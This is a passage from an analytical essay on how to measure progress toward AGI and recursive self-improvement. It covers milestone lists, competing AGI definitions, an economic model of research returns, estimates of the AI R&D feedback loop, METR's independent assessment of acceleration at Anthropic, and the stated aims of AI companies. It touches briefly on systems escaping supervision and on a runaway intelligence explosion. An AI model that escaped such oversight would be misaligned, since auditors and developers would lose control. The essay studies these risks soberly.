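How many of these milestones have been reached depends on how we read their vague wording. When Solomonoff wrote, Lenat had failed to get Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself. AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that build their successors, which is surely useful work on self-improvement. But if milestone C requires a machine to improve itself without people choosing what to try, these systems have not reached it. Milestone D is similarly unclear, because today's systems can read almost anything, yet many lose the text when the conversation ends unless other software saves it.

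Milestone F is even more ambiguous. Solomonoff put the number of creative computer scientists at several thousand at most, and thought that ten thousand copies of the machine from milestone E would have about the same computing capacity as that whole group. Companies can already run far more than ten thousand copies of a model, so if the number of copies were all that mattered, F would arrive almost as soon as E. But copies that share a blind spot may achieve less than the same number of scientists who disagree with each other. Solomonoff suspected that the comparison instead underestimates the machines, because the parts of one large machine could share their ideas in full detail, while scientists have to talk. Only results could settle this, and he did not say which results would count.

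Solomonoff also misjudged the order. He considered the general theory the critical bottleneck, but engineers built machines without it that read English and help to improve themselves. Someone who used his list to measure progress in 2015 would have seen no general theory and concluded that such machines would arrive at least five years after a discovery that might never come. Solomonoff allowed that something superficially like milestone E might arrive without a theory, but his list was still more useful for choosing what to build than for estimating how much work remained.

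Adams and colleagues, twelve researchers including Goertzel, gave up on a fixed order in their roadmap, which grew out of a 2009 workshop in Tennessee. For a goal, they borrowed the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's idea that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. They admitted that they began with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target, so they drew a landscape instead of a route. One side showed Piaget's stages of child development, and the other showed the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view of how children learn from other people and from their culture.

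They placed seven test scenarios on this landscape without saying which abilities a system should acquire first. Robotics researchers usually started with seeing and moving, while those who worked with logic started with language, and the group wanted a map that both could use. Leaving out the order was a sensible way to encourage cooperation, but it made the map much less useful for planning, because a team that passes one test cannot tell what to attempt next or how much remains.

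In the reading scenario, a system works through a primary-school reading curriculum and passes the tests that children take. AI systems have reached that standard. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had done better than about 93% of people taking the reading and writing part of the SAT, an American university entrance test. But GPT-4 learnt from an enormous quantity of text rather than by moving up through the school years, so its score is weaker evidence of its other abilities than the same score would be for a child.

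In the video-game scenario, a system must learn a wide range of games, including some its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controls. By 2015 DeepMind's Atari program had learnt dozens of games, but it needed separate training for each. The roadmap would measure success by the scores and by how long the system took to learn each game. However, it does not specify the range of games or how many a system would have to master.

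A third scenario puts a robot or a simulated character in a preschool with blocks, balls and a place for acting. The robot or character should think in a way "qualitatively" similar to a young child. The roadmap sets no score for this, so two observers could disagree about whether the same robot had passed.

Adams and colleagues also quote a warning that a design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the rest. This warning applies to every partial test. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not use its skill on any other problem without extensive reprogramming. Goertzel (2014) concluded that tests for full human-level AGI might be fairly simple, such as a robot graduating from university, while measures of partial progress remained controversial. NASA had both kinds of test, and a programme lasting decades needs measures of partial progress.

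### A probability instead of a distance

Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, offered what they described as the first objective measure of the singularity's approach, by which they meant the approach of an AGI that surpasses people. They used Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after some new evidence *e*:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e \mid h)\,P(h) + P(e \mid \text{not } h)\,P(\text{not } h)}$$

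They started at 50% and updated the figure for seven feats of AI, from Deep Blue's chess victory to a program that beat professional poker players. If a feat is three times as likely when AGI is coming as when it isn't, the formula raises 50% to 75%, and a second such feat raises it to 90%. They give these figures for reasoning, after two successes by DeepMind's Go-playing programs. They repeated the exercise for nine abilities, including learning, creativity and initiative, and averaged the results to get 83%.

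The average is hard to justify. If AGI needs all nine abilities and each is independent of the others, we should multiply the probabilities, which gives about 14%. The inputs are also subjective. Lara and colleagues cite the mathematician George Pólya's rule that confirming a prediction of a hypothesis adds almost no support for it if we would have expected the same result anyway. Many people expected a computer to win at chess whether or not AGI would follow, so by this rule Deep Blue's victory should have been weak evidence for AGI.

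The larger problem is that no value of the measure would show that AGI had been achieved. Even 100% would mean only that AGI was certain to come. The measure also can't fall, because its list of evidence includes only successes. One ability was scored at 60%, and its test was a set of sentences in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since mastered such sentences. Updating that score would raise the average, but a planner still wouldn't know how much work was left.

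### What would count as AGI?

AGI differs from an intelligence explosion, but it is the goal AI companies name most often, so its definitions have had more scrutiny. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No system does this in 2026 if physical work counts. The word "most" is also unclear, because a machine could outperform people in most occupations while those occupations accounted for a small share of wages.

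A later test was much easier to apply, because an accountant could check it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to recognise AGI only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI has not come close to that figure. But profit is a poor sign of general intelligence. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI, but the experts will still need a definition of it.

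*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed grades somewhat like the official levels for self-driving cars. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult at a wide range of mental tasks, an "expert" one would match the top 10%, and a "superhuman" one would outperform everybody. The paper placed the chatbots of 2023 below "competent". Today's leading models do better than the median adult on many tests, so someone could argue that they are now "competent". But the paper did not fix the list of tasks, and that argument can't be settled without one.

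*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides that standard into ten abilities worth 10% each, following a model that psychologists use for human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. This is the most useful of these definitions for planning, because a low score identifies a problem that researchers can work on.

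Using tests designed for people assumes that they measure the same thing in machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a single general ability. But Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. Even if she is wrong about people, a machine can do very well on exams and very poorly at remembering what happened last week, so its high scores on nine abilities are weak evidence about a tenth.

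François Chollet, an AI researcher who devised a set of puzzles for testing machines, suggested in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. This definition doesn't require a list of abilities. But failing to find such a test doesn't prove that none exists, so any claim that AGI has arrived would always be provisional. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an IBM explainer updated in July 2026, still reports no academic consensus about what would qualify.

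### Should researchers drop the goal?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that building AGI is bad engineering as well as a bad idea. In a 2024 paper, they argued that engineers test a product under the conditions it will be used in. For example, a bridge is designed for a maximum load, and a drug is meant to treat a particular disease at a particular dose. If a company advertises an algorithm that can act in any environment, nobody can specify the conditions to test it under. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope instead.

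No one can test a general AI system in every situation. This is a strong argument against claims that such a system has been shown to be safe in general, but a weaker one against building it. Employers cannot test a new doctor in every situation either, so they examine her for a particular job and supervise her. Inspectors could likewise approve a general AI system for one use at a time. But their approval would cover only that use, and a programme whose goal was generality would still have no test for generality. The comparison with the doctor also fails if the system is powerful enough to escape supervision.

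Gebru and Torres also trace the goal of AGI to the eugenics movement by way of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to surpass human limits. A goal's history may be a reason to examine the values behind it, but it doesn't determine whether anyone can specify the goal. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats people with very different beliefs as a single movement, and says that these people usually have a "very concrete vision of the future they want". Brennan's examples, which include settlements among the stars and immortality, are vivid end states but don't help a laboratory decide what to test next year.

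Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the research community's talk of AGI gives a false impression of agreement, because people who share the word want different things. They argue that it also makes bad science worse, since researchers who haven't said which result would count against them can later interpret almost any experiment as a step towards AGI. "General" has at least eight meanings in the field, such as handling many tasks, accepting many kinds of data, or coping with situations that were absent from training. A team that promises generality can put off deciding which of these it needs.

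Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that definitions contain unstated judgements about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter favours work that people pay for, which leaves out caring for a relative. Even Legg and Hutter's formula involves a choice, since it gives more weight to simple environments. Researchers may then adopt a goal because of luck or money, and exclude the people and academic fields that could have suggested a better one. As a warning, they cite the decades in which AI researchers neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems. They recommend pursuing many specific goals, spreading resources more widely and giving outsiders a greater say.

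The history of neural networks supports spreading resources, but it is less clear that the field has to abandon AGI, which could be one goal among many. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions, such as the levels Morris proposed, might avoid some of the traps. But they reply that people usually want AGI as a single unifying vision, and that no definition could control the hype around the word. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better goal, but it is no easier to test than AGI until someone specifies which people and which benefits.

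### Starting with a vague aim

Defenders of AGI can answer that sciences often begin with vague aims and sharpen them. In 1600 nobody could define temperature except by how hot or cold things felt. People then built glass tubes in which air or liquid expanded as it warmed. Their readings roughly matched the sense of touch and soon became reliable enough to correct it. For example, well water feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but its temperature is nearly the same all year. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He relied largely on measurements that scientists had made without such a definition.

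So a vague definition need not stop research at the start, and crude tests of AI may lead researchers to a better one. But different thermometers broadly agreed, whereas one AI system can seem superhuman on an exam and worse than a child at remembering what it did yesterday. AI developers could also gain billions by announcing that they had reached the goal, an incentive that people measuring temperature didn't have. The history of temperature is also a weaker precedent for a project to build something than for one to understand something, because funders of a building project need to know when it is finished.

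Lakatos's distinction helps to tell whether a definition is becoming more precise or merely changing. After Deep Blue's victory, many people who had regarded chess as a test of intelligence stopped doing so. Those who said that chess skill would not carry over to other problems had made a prediction that came true of Deep Blue, so they were not just making an excuse. A company that relaxes its definition until its latest product qualifies has made no such prediction. The same test applies to Hendrycks's ten-part score. If the zero for long-term memory matters as much as the score implies, GPT-5 should do badly in jobs that take a worker several weeks to learn, however well it does in exams. Employers could check this.

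## When would self-improvement keep accelerating, and can that be measured?

A laboratory could test whether an AI system improves its successor better than human experts would, but before expecting an intelligence explosion, it would also need to know whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), Yudkowsky argued that improvements would speed up in this way, using the arithmetic that Chalmers later repeated for his "speed explosion". Once machines do the research, if the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, all the doublings fit into four years. Solomonoff had reached a similar conclusion in 1985, with an equation that gave infinite growth at a moment he called the "infinity point".

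The argument tacitly assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In chip making, later doublings of the number of transistors on a chip needed far more researchers than the early ones did. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, machines that are twice as fast have twice as much to do, so every doubling still takes two years and growth never speeds up. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and growth slows down.

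### A model of self-improvement

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it goes on, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of AI technology. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by efficiency, so *A* doubles if a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing power. By one such measure, the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *dA/dt* is the speed at which *A* rises. *R* is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and *c* is a constant that depends on the units.

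The exponent *λ* describes how much extra researchers help. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth the same team can achieve.

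Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, with any new constant absorbed into *c*:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If *λ* is greater than *β*, growth speeds up as the technology improves. Researchers often write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times *A* doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

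The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2 to the power −(*λ* − *β*) times as long as the one before.

| *λ* − *β* | *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Above 1 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | About 41 months |
| 0 | Exactly 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| −0.5 | Below 1 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | No limit |

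When *λ* − *β* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.707 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the whole infinite series of doublings would take 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. The first five doublings take almost 34 months and make the technology 32 times as efficient. The next five take only six months and increase its efficiency another 32-fold. No real technology becomes infinitely efficient, so some physical limit would stop this growth, but the technology could improve a great deal before then.

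When *λ* − *β* is −0.5, AI still improves forever, but the first ten doublings take about 75 years. They take ten years when the difference is 0, and a little over three years when it is 0.5. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument is the case where *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down if *r* were below 1.

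### Estimates of the returns

Computer chess offers some of the best evidence on *r*. Programmers have spent years improving Stockfish, a free chess program, and anyone can measure how much stronger each version is by having versions play each other. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates *r* for computer chess at 0.825. With *λ* at 1, a doubling that took 12 months would be followed by doublings of about 14 and 16 months, so a chess program that improved itself would do so more and more slowly. The paper also covers computer vision, learning by trial and reward, and programs that solve logical and planning problems, but the data for these were poorer.

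The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research input. If efficiency and research input both triple every year, *r* is 1. Erdil and colleagues warn that this method probably greatly overstates the returns in chess. If research input stopped growing altogether, for example, the existing researchers would still make some progress for years, and dividing by zero would make *r* infinite. Erdil and colleagues also found remarkably weak statistical evidence that the usual measure of research input affects American productivity at all, so even much larger data sets may not give a reliable answer.

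Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought studied an intelligence explosion driven only by better software, with no new chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, a range that includes all three cases in the table. They estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. If *r* is as likely to be between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6, and so on through the range, its middle value is 1.2 and the chance that it is above 1 is about 58%.

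### A million copies

The most immediate effect of fully automating AI R&D would be a jump in the number of researchers. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a paper of 28 September 2026 by Alan Chan and colleagues, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

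How much this would help depends on *λ*. Multiplying research input by 1,000 multiplies the speed of progress by 1,000 to the power *λ*, which is about 32 if *λ* is 0.5 but only about 2 if *λ* is 0.1.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the gain from running many agents in parallel would be small. He found that doing so solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that there are fewer experiments than he would like. The blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, mentions a contrary example. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. But we can't tell from one success how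 many agents it needed, or whether a tenth as many would have done nearly as well.

### Waiting for the computers

The model also assumes that research consists only of thinking. AI researchers test their ideas by training AI models, which requires chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of its products. If thinking takes 70% of the time on a project and waiting for experiments takes the other 30%, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 3.3 times as fast.

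Supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis reply that better researchers would need less computing power. They could choose experiments more carefully, try ideas on small models first, and stop bad runs early. More efficient methods would also let the same chips run more experiments.

Whether this is enough depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies split their spending between staff and chips as relative prices changed. One version of their analysis implied that companies could easily replace one with the other, while another implied that neither was much use without the other.

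Small experiments may also be a poor guide to large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that methods had been improving by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements therefore seem to pay off only with a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which capability *C* depends on efficiency *A* and training compute *T* like this:

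$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose *T* stays at 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect. Self-improvement on fixed hardware would then stop, however good the AI researchers were. But Gundlach's finding might have a different cause. Companies kept buying more chips, so their researchers had little reason to look for methods that would work without more chips. AI researchers limited to fixed hardware might find such methods.

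Automation could also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making an existing model run faster, and less in designing a new kind of model. Early acceleration is weaker evidence of an explosion than it looks, because a growth spurt starts in the same way.

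In practice, companies keep buying chips, and World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If better AI earns more money and companies spend it on chips and data, this forms another loop. For progress to keep accelerating, the combined strength of the loops then has to exceed 1, so a research loop of strength 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5 could together sustain acceleration that neither could alone. But the economic loop is slower, because it needs factories and power stations as well as programs, and it can meet local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

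### Signs in the economy

If machines were causing explosive growth across the whole economy, ordinary statistics should show it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021. He reasoned that if machines could replace workers ever more easily, the owners of machines and software would receive a growing share of all income. The stock of machines and software would also grow faster than output, and productivity would grow faster and faster.

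Most of Nordhaus's tests did not indicate an approaching singularity. The share of income going to owners of capital had risen, as the theory predicted, but slowly. The stock of capital was not growing faster than output, and productivity growth had slowed. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, and that even the favourable trends would take about a century or more to produce one.

His data mostly predate today's AI, but more recent evidence from businesses doesn't suggest the tests would now give different results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

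Nordhaus's tests are better suited to a singularity defined as accelerating change than to one defined as an intelligence explosion. AI research needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, such as writing and optimising code. These could improve explosively while the broad capabilities that most businesses pay for improved much more slowly. National statistics might therefore not show the explosion until long after it had begun in a laboratory, if they ever showed it.

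### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate for AI research itself, starting with *r*. They put *r* at 1 because methods had been getting about three times as efficient each year and research input had also been growing about threefold. This figure comes from the simple division of growth rates that Erdil and colleagues warned about.

If *r* is 1, research effort must at least double every time efficiency doubles, or growth will slow. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each extra point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

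They then estimated how much each point had actually raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. At the time of the earlier model, researchers had no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop has about three fifths of the strength it would need to sustain itself.

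This conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which methods improve tenfold a year. If research input still grew only threefold, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But they think the engineers' fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. If AI had only doubled their productivity, each point would have been worth about 4%, which is below both thresholds.

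Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't rely on self-reported productivity. Older data suggest that improving a model by one point is equivalent to running about 15–30% more copies of the weaker model. Total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be at least half if the figure is 30%, and the whole budget if it is 15%. Companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means the computing share must have started at 1% or less.

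Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the estimate of 9% against 15% implies only about 1.7 times. He thinks even fully autonomous AI researchers would face diminishing returns at every step. He still expects progress to stay extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

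Chan and colleagues worry more about what happens once the research is fully automated. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), they estimate that research progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing obstructs it. They write that the intelligence explosion has not begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they also accept that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it.

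Training time is one such obstacle. Exame reports that training a large model takes three months or more. At ten times the present speed, the field would make more than two years' progress during one training run. The AI researchers would have to either improve models without retraining them from the start or learn to train them much faster. The tenfold estimate assumes that they would do one or the other.

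### A doubling inside one company

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and employs two of the economists on Cunningham's team. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the test scores of Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration. It attributed most of it to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

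Many people who follow the subject had expected less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders found the trend hard to see because it becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can argue that there was one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace.

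AI could double the speed of research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose AI assistance doubled a company's research effort once and then stopped getting better. Growth would double immediately, then gradually slow as ideas became harder to find. In a self-sustaining acceleration, growth would keep speeding up even with no new chips or staff. Anthropic's computing power and workforce have both been growing, so we can't yet use its record to distinguish the two.

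Employees' impressions don't settle the question either. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. By Cunningham's arithmetic, a doubling meets the threshold only if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher, since 1.15 to the fifth power is about 2. But the answers came from informal polls and interviews, and in May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey as weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Even if employees are 12 times as productive at writing code, the research as a whole may speed up much less, because much of it is not coding.

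Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

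Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports less dramatic data from another company, OpenAI. The length of real research tasks that AI completes there at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts implied. He thinks test scores mislead because the tests favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. His figures and METR's come from different companies and measure different things, so both could be right. AI may be speeding up the parts of research that are easy to check while the other parts limit overall progress, as would happen in a growth spurt.

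### What a programme could track

A laboratory could measure several of the quantities in the model to estimate how close it is to self-sustaining acceleration. The table draws on data that Cunningham and colleagues have gathered and on their list of what they would like companies to publish.

| Quantity | How to track it | What outsiders know in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of methods | The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability | Estimates range from about 3 to 10 times better each year, with little data since 2024 |
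| Research input | Staff, experiments and AI researchers, weighted by spending | Staff at leading companies grew about 2–3 times a year, but nobody has published the spending on AI researchers |
| Gain in research from a better model | Trials that assign the newer model to some teams at random | Mostly self-reports |
| How well thinking replaces experiments | Trials that vary teams' staff and chips at random | Inconclusive |
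| Whether *r* stays the same above human level | No known method | A guess |
| Whether narrow gains spread to other abilities | Comparing coding tests with results in other work | A guess about the future |

Companies already have the records for the first two rows. The trials would cost more, especially if they gave whole teams extra chips, though a company could save money by using AI researchers instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. Their answers would only be opinions, but would show whether they expected extra chips or extra thinking to help more.

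Chan and colleagues want governments to require some of these figures. Companies would report how much of their research they had automated, how fast their AI was improving, how they divided their research spending, and whether AI made important research decisions. Chan and colleagues also propose placing auditors inside the companies. METR now sees such data only when a company allows it.

Even with good records, people could disagree about when a danger point had passed. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

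The last two rows of the table are harder to estimate because past measurements may not apply. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over past models probably understates what the next one will add. Diminishing returns could have the opposite effect. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, because they did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks.

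A company could test the loop directly by giving a team of AI researchers a fixed set of chips, letting them use each improved model they produced, and timing the doublings. Two or three consecutive doublings, each clearly shorter than the last, would be good evidence that *r* was above 1, at least for now. But if *r* were above 1, the test would itself be the start of an intelligence explosion, and in the first case in the table the team would have only about 14 months left after the third doubling.

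## Do today's AI laboratories have such a programme?

The leading AI companies have the staff, chips and models to try something like that test. It is harder to tell whether they want a self-sustaining acceleration, because they mix aims, forecasts and warnings in their public statements, sometimes on the same page.

### What the companies say they want

Among the large companies, OpenAI states its aim most directly. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, it says it wants to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision and makes progress on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also considers progress towards aligned recursive self-improvement (RSI) important for its mission. But it says the benefits of automated research don't make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that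 it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely.

Altman (2025) was bolder in *The Gentle Singularity*, announcing that "the takeoff has started" and describing OpenAI as, before anything else, a superintelligence research company. His evidence was more modest. He cited scientists' reports that AI made them two or three times as productive, and called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) pointed out that he meant people using AI to build better AI, not a fully automated process. By July 2026 he was telling a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

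In Altman's account the singularity "happens bit by bit", and people get used to each wonder before the next one arrives. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. Altman may be right about how the singularity would feel, but a research programme can't use his version as its end state, because there is no point at which anyone could say the work had succeeded or failed.

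Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a better goal in this respect, because observers can at least ask whether each system is better than the last at producing its successor. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) suspects that RSI has become OpenAI's "new AGI". It does share a weakness with AGI, in that OpenAI hasn't said what result would show that it had reached "aligned, full RSI".

Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement (RSI) as something to expect and prepare for. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company calls RSI "not inevitable" but thinks it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. It believes slowing down would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it, and expects it would slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Meanwhile, it is handing more and more of its AI development to its own model, Claude.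 Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, counts Anthropic among the companies focusing on RSI. Anthropic's position is close to that of the governments in Vinge's argument, which keep building the machine even though they fear it.

OpenAI also warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

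Google DeepMind's declared goal is AGI. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which is a forecast. Axios reports that in August 2026 he handed over the daily running of the laboratory to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and concentrate on the future of AGI. Meta's stated aim is to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". The blogger prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, quotes Zuckerberg's 2025 claim that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and notes that people usually take such remarks to be about the general pace of AI progress.

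Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. The company announced that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. But the announcement gave no intermediate results, so outsiders had no way to tell how close the company was to its goal.

Some newer companies focus on building AI that improves itself. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue this goal. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with several other researchers to launch Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research and to use its system first on its own AI architectures. Google is supplying Discovery Loop with money and computing power. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of a rival laboratory, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement.

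These two new companies plainly aim at recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI does so with reservations. Anthropic expects it, warns of it and contributes to it. Google DeepMind, Meta and Safe Superintelligence aim at systems that might be capable of it. That is a different aim, because a company could build an AGI and then choose not to use it to build its successor.

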